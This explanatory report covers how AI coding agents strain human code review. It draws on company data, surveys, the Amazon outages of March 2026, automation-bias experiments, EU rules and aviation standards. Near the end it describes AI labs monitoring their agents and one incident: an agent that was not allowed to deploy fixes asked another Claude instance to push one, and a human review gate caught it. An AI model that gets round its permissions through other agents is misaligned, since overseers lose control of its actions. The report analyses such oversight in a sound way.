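By April 2026 the company had more developers and each produced more, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

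He and colleagues also distinguished substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approved the change without commenting. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about half.

People were reviewing more than before, which these percentages don't show. There were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. Applying the percentages to those numbers shows roughly how the extra pull requests were split.

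| Human review received | Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Per 310 pull requests in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two thirds, but the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer continued to comment in about three reviews a month, while approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

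A silent approval does not prove that nobody read the code. The reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing to add, or discussed it with the author in person, as many of the reviewers at Microsoft did. An automated reviewer may already have raised the minor points. Silent approvals were also common at this company before AI wrote much of its code. But the reviewer may instead have glanced at the change and trusted the automated review, which would be automation bias. The records do not include how long anyone spent reading.

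A survey at another company gives some reason to suspect that reviews became shallower. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Among the respondents who were asked how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said that many people "rubber stamp" pull requests.

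Developers at the company He and colleagues studied may still have been able to read all the changed code. The average developer there changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At Baum and colleagues' rate of 520 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have taken about 10 hours at first and 24 hours later. If all the developers had shared the reading equally, each would have needed about five and a half hours a week by April 2026, which is as long as many developers already spend on review. That is far less than the year or more one person would have needed to read the new version of Bun. But reading at that speed might not have achieved much, since Baum's reviewers missed about two thirds of the defects in the large changes.

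### What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose a team can review 100 pull requests a week and its developers start opening 150. The backlog grows by 50 every week. After ten weeks, 500 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits five weeks for review. The team can delay this by adding reviewers or giving them more time. If that isn't enough, merging slows to the pace of review, reviewers spend less time on each change, or machines take over some of the reviewing.

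*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes the same argument from the theory of constraints, a management theory that speeding up one step of a process does not raise output if a later step is the slowest. It cites figures from Faros AI, a vendor that analyses engineering data, showing that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. These figures suggest that the slowest step can take much longer before it stops extra work from getting through.

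All three effects appear in the records that He and colleagues analysed, and merging slowed first. The time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first saved change to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

The overall time fell because a smaller share of pull requests went through the slower kind of review, in which a person writes a comment. Before the target, people had commented on as many as 48% of merged pull requests in some months, compared with 21% by the end. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure was about 63 hours before volume began to climb, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company also began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

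The rise from 63 hours to 73 is weak evidence that reviewers became slower. If the company let simple changes skip human review, the remaining ones would be harder on average and take longer even if reviewers worked at the same speed. The monthly figures for the slowest tenth are also noisy.

The researchers also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision and drew about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the researchers interpret the difference as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the code, rather than that authors had more to fix. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the size adjustment missed.

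In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of developers who used AI for review said it made them faster. Yet those who used AI were no less likely than those who didn't to have trouble keeping up with reviews, and on average they reported slightly more difficulty. AI probably did not cause that difficulty, since people with heavy loads may have been more likely to turn to it. One interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing would otherwise have taken all day.

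### Whether quality held

If hurried reviews let more faulty code through, the company should have had to revert, or undo, more changes. He et al. found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers started using AI.

The number of reverts can grow even as their share of pull requests falls. If a company goes from 2 reverts in 100 pull requests to 5 in 310, the share falls from 2% to 1.6% although the number more than doubles. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened about 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so reverts rose in number but fell as a share. The measure also doesn't link reverts to the pull requests they undid, so it cannot show whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than others.

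The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat and warn that it is weak evidence about quality. If reviewers become more lenient, they will merge more faulty code, which keeps the merge rate high.

Bug fixes are more informative than merges. Developers often fix a faulty change without reverting it, and coding agents probably make this easier. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes, a larger rise than for pull requests overall. Agents may have been clearing old bugs, or people may have been repairing faults in new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which because they did not have the company's list of reported bugs.

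They tried to find out by looking at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so most of the difference in bug fixes seems to come from people doing more of everything, rather than from AI-written code needing more repairs. The researchers' direct estimate of the remaining gap was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Extending the period to two weeks gave a similar result. The test would miss a repair that a colleague made or one that came months later, and it did not check whether the fix touched the same files.

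None of these measures covers incidents such as an outage or a loss of customers' data, how hard the code will be to change later, or who still understands it. If nobody noticed the mistaken delivery charge in the online shop example, nobody would revert the change that caused it, and the revert rate would look just as good.

The loss of knowledge would probably take even longer to appear. When a pull request gets no human review, its author may be the only person who knows why the code is there, and an author who accepted the agent's work unread may know very little. The company would find out when a developer left, or when an agent failed to fix something and a person had to take over. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, which left only about five months of data on work at that scale. He et al. claim only that their results are evidence against a sudden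 drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out other harms.

### How much one company can show

This company was a favourable place to introduce coding agents because it wanted its developers to experiment, put no limit on spending, and had many new repositories. In repositories created since 2022, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically significant. He et al. therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. AI should also put less pressure on reviewers at companies where it raises output less.

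Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. A developer might have started using it in the same month as taking on a busier project, and the method would then attribute some of the extra output to AI. Developers' output had been steady before they started using AI, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the increase, but another change that began in the same month could.

The evidence about review is weaker still, because it describes one company over time without a comparison group. People clearly reviewed a smaller share of the code, but the records are not enough to determine how much of that decline was due to the volume of AI-written changes and how much to the company's decisions about which changes people should review.

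The comparisons of AI-written changes with others also depend on a label that the company attached, and the researchers could not see how. If developers gave agents the safer tasks, AI-written changes could look as good as the others even if agents wrote worse code. The label also does not always match the records of who used the tools. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. This mismatch matters less for the gain in output, which the researchers based on the tool records.

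### What programmers report elsewhere

Programmers at many other companies describe the same pressure on review and offer explanations for it. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Agarwal had also worked on the study of the company. A language model gave short labels to relevant passages, working from neutral, critical and appreciative points of view. The researchers then built by hand a diagram of what practitioners thought caused what, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

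Many of the writers thought that engineers reviewed code less carefully when they had more of it to review. One argued that an engineer who has to review 200 AI-written pull requests in a few weeks will skim them. Others described growing so tired of reviewing that they stopped caring about doing it well. Less careful review could explain why silent approvals grew so much faster than written comments at the company, but these accounts are not enough to confirm that it does.

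Some writers also found that polished code made reviewers less careful, because it looked like the work of a competent programmer. If they are right, the readable style that Temkulkiat and colleagues found in agents' code has a drawback. Other writers read AI-written code with extra suspicion, which took longer but caught more errors.

Reviewers also complained that nobody could tell them the reason for a piece of code, so they had to reconstruct it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said it was more common than before AI for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it was less common. Asking the author helps little when the author only passes the question to an agent.

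Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop that could make review steadily worse. Reviewers who skim a change learn less about the system, so they find the next change harder to judge and have less to teach their colleagues. Newman and colleagues found some evidence that teaching had declined, since 62% of respondents agreed that reviews felt less like opportunities for mentoring and 19% disagreed. Half also agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. It was less clear whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, since 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. One interviewee was reluctant to automate reviewing completely because it was the main way of keeping up with the product.

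The texts are limited evidence. Enthusiastic early users and companies that sell review tools write more than most people, and a language model may have written some of the texts. They show what practitioners believe about causes, but not how large the effects are or how often they occur.

Human review of agents' work became more common on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, while it was becoming less common at the company. Using public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that people merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people.

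Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a review. For about 40% of the agents' pull requests on GitHub, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The developer may well catch defects, but no second person learns what the code does.

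Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies had helped. The most popular, which 27% of respondents placed among the two most useful, was expecting authors to review their own changes before asking a colleague. Telling reviewers what the author intended came next, at 26%. These results are also opinions, and neither remedy reduces the number of changes that someone has to read.

Some of the writers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues wanted companies to decide which changes need human review at all. Under one policy, people approve only the most important changes, and automated checks handle the rest. The writers expected this to shorten waiting times and an approval rule covering every change to lengthen them.

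## Rules that require human approval: Amazon and the EU AI Act

When developers submit more changes than their colleagues can examine, a company can require particular people to approve the riskiest ones. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had adopted such a rule after a series of failures on its shopping site. Amazon denies adopting the rule and disputes AI's role in the failures. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for certain AI systems.

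### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. Three days earlier, checkout had shown wrong delivery times, leading to about 120,000 lost orders.

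Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, went over the failures at a weekly meeting on 10 March. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen a briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single error affected a great deal. The briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that, under a new rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any change they made with AI assistance. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* gives the same account. The Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the briefing, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

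Amazon published a statement rejecting much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon gave no date for the incident, but it may be the 2 March failure, which the internal documents link to Amazon's AI assistant Q.

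Both sides therefore accept that the outages happened and that bad advice from an AI tool played some part in one of them. Amazon still calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" because it blames the systems that let one engineer's mistake spread so far. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't mean the advice had no effect. It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the longer run of incidents, which Treadwell dated from the third quarter of 2025. The first draft of the briefing suggests that somebody at Amazon thought it had. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment.

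The two accounts of the approval rule may conflict less than they seem to. The documents that NDTV describes set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. For each change, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". As described, the reset covers any change to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI to make it, so Amazon could introduce the reset and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users.

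Amazon had already added human approval after an earlier failure. In December 2025, its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage after engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, according to a Financial Times report cited in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon attributed the outage to an engineer whose account had broader permissions than expected, and told GeekWire that the same thing could happen with any tool or with manual work. But The Stack reports that AWS also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the live system), without specifying who counts as a peer.

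Senior sign-off might not have prevented the failures in March. According to the internal documents, the change that caused the outage of 5 March went live without passing through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. Requiring another signature would have stopped it only if the deployment software also blocked unsigned changes. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer's sign-off could have helped only if the engineer knew that the page was out of date.

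### What a signature adds

An approval rule can make someone accountable for a change afterwards and give someone the authority to stop it beforehand. Neither guarantees that anyone understands the change well enough to predict what it will do.

Suppose the online shop described earlier requires a senior engineer to approve the change to how it stores order totals. She sees a short, readable change and a passing test suite, and approves it. She is accountable for the change and had the authority to reject it, but she did not know that the delivery rule in another file relied on the old totals. The developer who wrote the delivery rule might have seen the problem at once, but has no say under the approval rule.

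Managers can assign accountability and authority in a policy, but the approver still has to learn how the system works by reading the code, working on the system or questioning people who have.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, favours accountability without approval of each step. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that people who have to approve an agent's actions again and again do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. He would instead hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, which he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf.

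This arrangement makes it clear who is to blame, which may make people more careful about what they ask agents to do, but it doesn't help them judge whether a particular change is safe. Amazon therefore also limits what each agent can do, with task-dependent permissions and fixed bans on destructive actions. These limits replace some of the approver's authority, and fatigue doesn't affect them. But they only block actions that someone has thought to forbid, and the change to the shop's totals would not break any of these rules.

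IBM has criticised approval by "humans in the loop" more sharply, as "liability laundering". Its concern seems to be that a company can shift blame for a fault onto an approver who had no realistic chance of finding it.

There are still good reasons to require approval. It slows releases, which is useful when a faulty one can stop millions of orders, and it directs limited attention to the systems where errors do the most harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Rogelberg interviewed, objects to "speed for its own sake", not to using AI to write code. An approver can also ask for a smaller change, a better explanation or another test. Authors who expect those requests may prepare for them, which can improve a change before the approver reads it.

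An experienced approver may also know things that the code does not show. David Loker, of the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. Deploying it would have brought down the database. Loker thought the code might have passed a quick review, which suggests that approvers need enough time as well as seniority.

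A senior engineer who signed off on the work of six developers, each changing as much code as the average developer at the company He and colleagues studied, would have to read about 75,000 lines a month. At Baum and colleagues' rate of 520 lines an hour, this would take 144 hours, or nearly a full working month. If Amazon's two reviewers each read everything, the total doubles. A rule that covers only the most critical systems would require much less reading, if developers spend only a small part of their time on those systems.

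If approvers cannot keep up, either changes wait or approval stops being much of a check, as the growth in approvals without comment at He's company suggests. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether," though one engineer cannot speak for the whole company. The burden on senior staff also shows up in a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

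PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, leaving fewer people to do the extra checking. But Roytburg reports that the October round fell mostly on middle managers, so the number of senior engineers who could sign off on code may have fallen much less.

An approver who signs without reading could look productive for months, and counting signatures would not reveal the problem. In a memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, although he says they have tracked useful results so far. He prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes but admits that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends.

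### Experiments on automation bias

An approver who has enough time may still trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output without adequate checking, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a code reviewer who checks less carefully because an automated reviewer found nothing may miss a bug. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

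Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* In a simulated flight task, students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

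Both groups could see the gauges, so the students with the aid had all the information they needed, but they had stopped looking at it as closely. A reviewer with the full source code on screen is in a similar position, except that checking code takes far longer than checking a gauge.

A rule that requires senior approval assumes that experience helps, but the people in the simulator were students. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this assumption with 27 radiologists. They read 50 breast X-rays and placed each in a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. For each X-ray, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

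| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience mattered when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time in those cases. There were only five of them, so the 46% is a rough figure. These results support choosing senior approvers, but they also suggest that seniority alone is not enough.

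*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a more recent experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, while those with error-free advice scored 85%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors could ignore the advice, and their training had included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

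Requiring a second approver may help less than one would expect. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that an automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training focused on automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. The crews worked together, so two reviewers who examine a change separately might do better, as long as neither relies on the other to read it carefully.

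Accountability does seem to help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer errors due to automation bias. This is some support for requiring signatures and for Brandwine's approach. But participants in such experiments can avoid errors by looking at a few gauges. Someone accountable for 75,000 lines a month may be unable to check them all, even if they want to.

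These experiments show that automation bias occurs among students and experts, with old and new technology. None of them involved code review, so the percentages could be quite different for programmers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, addresses automation bias in Article 14, which governs human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess whether people qualify for credit or public benefits, or mark exams. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

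A program does not become high-risk merely because an AI wrote it, so Article 14 would not cover an ordinary payroll program written entirely by a coding agent. It would generally cover a model that ranks job applicants, even if people wrote all the surrounding software. Amazon's reported approvals apply to software changes before release, while Article 14 concerns oversight of an AI system while it is in use.

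The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the article's fourth paragraph, the people assigned to oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
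- interpret the output correctly, using whatever methods of interpretation are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The last two abilities amount to authority. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The first three abilities involve understanding the system's behaviour rather than its code. Someone overseeing a hiring model might need to know that it scores applicants with career breaks unreliably, and to notice when it starts rejecting nearly everyone, but would not need to explain how its internal calculations produced a score. An engineer can likewise use a radio chip with an unexplained layout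 after measuring how it responds.

This standard is realistic, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its output. But an overseer who knows a system's general weaknesses may still be unable to tell whether a particular output is wrong. Someone who sees only an applicant's score, for example, has little basis for overriding it. Overseers can use their authority well only if they have some independent information, such as the application itself, and time to look at it.

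Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per overseer. A regulator could argue that an overseer responsible for thousands of outputs a day cannot oversee them effectively, while a company that wants to keep its overseers' workload high could argue that they can.

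Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection by itself. In the study of crews, training about the bias prevented only some of the errors, and the doctors in Pakistan made mistakes despite their training. A better design might require overseers to record a judgement before seeing the system's output, or occasionally insert a known error to see if they notice. Article 14 permits such measures but does not specifically require them.

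For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the article requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification should be safer than the shared work of the crews in the experiment, though both people can still trust the same wrong match.

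Companies do not yet have to comply with these requirements. The original deadline for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties shortly before then. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how well Article 14 works in practice.

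### Laws and standards that require evidence

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, list the main outside components, test and review the product's security regularly, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also keep technical documentation showing that it has done this. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but some important categories, such as certain firewalls, need an outside assessor.

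The act does not require any person to understand the code. A manufacturer could have agents write a product and run most of the security tests, as long as it produces the evidence and takes responsibility for the product. But it must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If it learns that attackers are exploiting one, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A company may find the deadlines difficult to meet if nobody there can explain its product, so the act still gives manufacturers a reason to maintain some understanding.

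Aviation requires much more detailed evidence. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, sets out how to develop and check aircraft software. Regulators including the US Federal Aviation Administration accept it as a way to show that such software is safe enough to fly. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. The number of required objectives rises from none at level E to 71 at level A.

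Much of this evidence concerns traceability. At the stricter levels, developers write high-level requirements for the software, derive more detailed ones from them, and link these to the code that implements them. They also link the requirements to tests and the tests to their results. The links must work in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. If there isn't one, the developers must remove the code, add the missing requirement or justify keeping the code. Traceability thus puts in writing the links between lines and goals that Letovsky thought a mental model needs.

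In the online shop, traceability would link the delivery function to a requirement for free delivery on orders over $50. A developer who changed the meaning of an order's total would have to analyse what else the change affected, and could follow the links to the delivery rule. The developer would see the problem only if the requirement specified whether the $50 was before or after discounts. Traceability also depends on documents that give the real reason for each line, and the documentation for IREC did not.

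For level A software, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. Consider a simplified rule for reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing:

```
if on_ground and (slow or override):
    allow_reverse_thrust()
```

Three true-or-false conditions have eight combinations, but testers can meet the standard with four. They begin with an aircraft that is on the ground and slow, with the override off, which allows reverse thrust. Changing only `on_ground` to false should prevent it, and so should changing only `slow` to false. With `slow` still false and the aircraft on the ground, turning on `override` should allow it again. Each condition has now changed the outcome while the other two stayed the same, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage.

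DO-178C comes closer than the other rules here to requiring that someone understand the code. A person who reviews a piece of code has to judge whether it does what its detailed requirement specifies, and for the most critical software the reviewer often has to be someone other than the author. But nobody has to understand the whole program, and the standard allows tools to do some of the checking. If nobody verifies a tool's output, the developers generally have to qualify the tool first by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for the job. A supplement to the standard also accepts formal proof in place of some tests. An agent could therefore write aircraft software, but its code would need the same links, reviews and tests as a person's.

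The work is slow and expensive, which is acceptable for a flight control system that rarely changes but would be very hard to sustain at a company whose developers each open more than 40 pull requests a month. Agents could produce the links too, but someone would have to check them, and a plausible link to the wrong requirement could mislead a reviewer as easily as a plausible but wrong line of code.

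An Illinois law known as SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. An auditor reading code full-time for a year would get through only about as much as the Bun rewrite contains, so auditors will presumably have to rely mainly on the developer's records, procedures and test results. They could check whether a company carried out the reviews it promised, and sample some to see how thorough they were. A company could pass such an audit even if none of its employees understood most of the code its models had written.

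## AI laboratories whose models write and review their code

The companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to write most of their own code. Some of this code is ordinary business software, but some trains the next model, tests its safety, and monitors what it does. Anthropic describes this arrangement in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude already helps run experiments, prepare training data, evaluate models, audit their safety, and write and review code.

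Errors in this kind of software are unusually serious because they can hide other problems. Suppose a laboratory sends a new model 1,000 dangerous requests and works out the share of unsafe answers like this:

```
unsafe = [r for r in results if r.finished and r.unsafe]
rate = len(unsafe) / len(results)
```

If 400 of 1,000 answers run out of time and 60 of the other 600 are unsafe, the program reports an unsafe rate of 6% because it divides by all 1,000. The rate among finished answers is 10%, and the rate among the rest is unknown. People have little reason to look for the mistake, because the program doesn't crash, no customer complains, and the model looks safer. If the laboratory then has the model write the next set of tests, it is relying on a model that it never measured properly.

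In writing about AI systems that develop their own successors, OpenAI acknowledges that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### How much of the code the models write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most clearly defined figure. In May 2026, more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production could be attributed to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure excludes scripts and experimental code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. Some of Claude's work is also missing from the records, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed well under a fifth of the merged code.

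Other figures are based on different counts. In January, according to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while the engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote all of his code. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributes over 90% of code "contributions" in September to Claude. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic admits no outsider has verified several of its internal metrics. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn.

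These percentages show who wrote the code, but not how well anyone understands it. An engineer who plans every function and reads the result may know a program well without typing any of it. A newer Anthropic index, published in September 2026 and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, comes closer to measuring that understanding. It rates the company's AI research and development from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the model "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

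By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. It based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The difference between AL3 and AL4 affects how well people understand the work, because someone who directs each step knows roughly how the result came about, while a supervisor who only made the request has to find that out afterwards.

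Outsiders can check very little about how AI laboratories use models to write and review code. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". These companies also sell coding tools, so reporting that AI writes a high percentage of their code helps advertise those tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both the extent and the effects of automation, including whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace.

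### What people at the laboratories still read

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's prospectus gives an average for the following three months of more than 45 times the 2024 level, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. If reading one colleague's daily output took half an hour in 2024, it would take four hours at eight times the volume and more than 22 hours at 45 times, so nobody can be reading all of it unless the 2024 baseline was tiny.

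Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, which calculates how much the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of the total time and everything else becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 3.6 times as fast. However fast the models write, the process can't become more than five times as fast unless review also speeds up. This gives a laboratory a strong reason to automate review as well.

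Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, that a team of agents reviewed nearly every pull request at the company, because many had been getting "skims rather than deep reads". The fullest account of the current arrangement is *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. Several agents examine each pull request. Each looks for a narrow class of problem, using records of past incidents, and must write a proof that each finding is valid. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has grown from 16% to 54%.

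Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for what Clinton calls "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases require human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes, and people later check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward the riskier ones. Clinton writes that engineers own final approval. For a change that Claude approved and nobody sampled, this seems to make someone responsible for the code without requiring that anyone has read it. He doesn't specify whether code that trains or evaluates models counts as critical, the detail that matters most for oversight.

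Checking a sample of changes is much more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single one. Suppose people read 5% of the automatically approved changes and notice 35% of the faults in them, the rate at which Baum and colleagues' reviewers found defects in large changes. A fault in one change, such as a wrong line in an evaluation script, then has less than a 2% chance of being noticed. If the same fault appears in 100 changes, the chance that someone notices it is about 83%, assuming each reading is an independent chance to notice it.

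People also read some records of what the agents do while they work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system went through the records afterwards and marked about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People therefore have to trust software to choose which transcripts they read, though it may well choose the right ones.

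Human checks still matter when models write and review code. Clinton describes an incident-response agent that was allowed to diagnose faults but not to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

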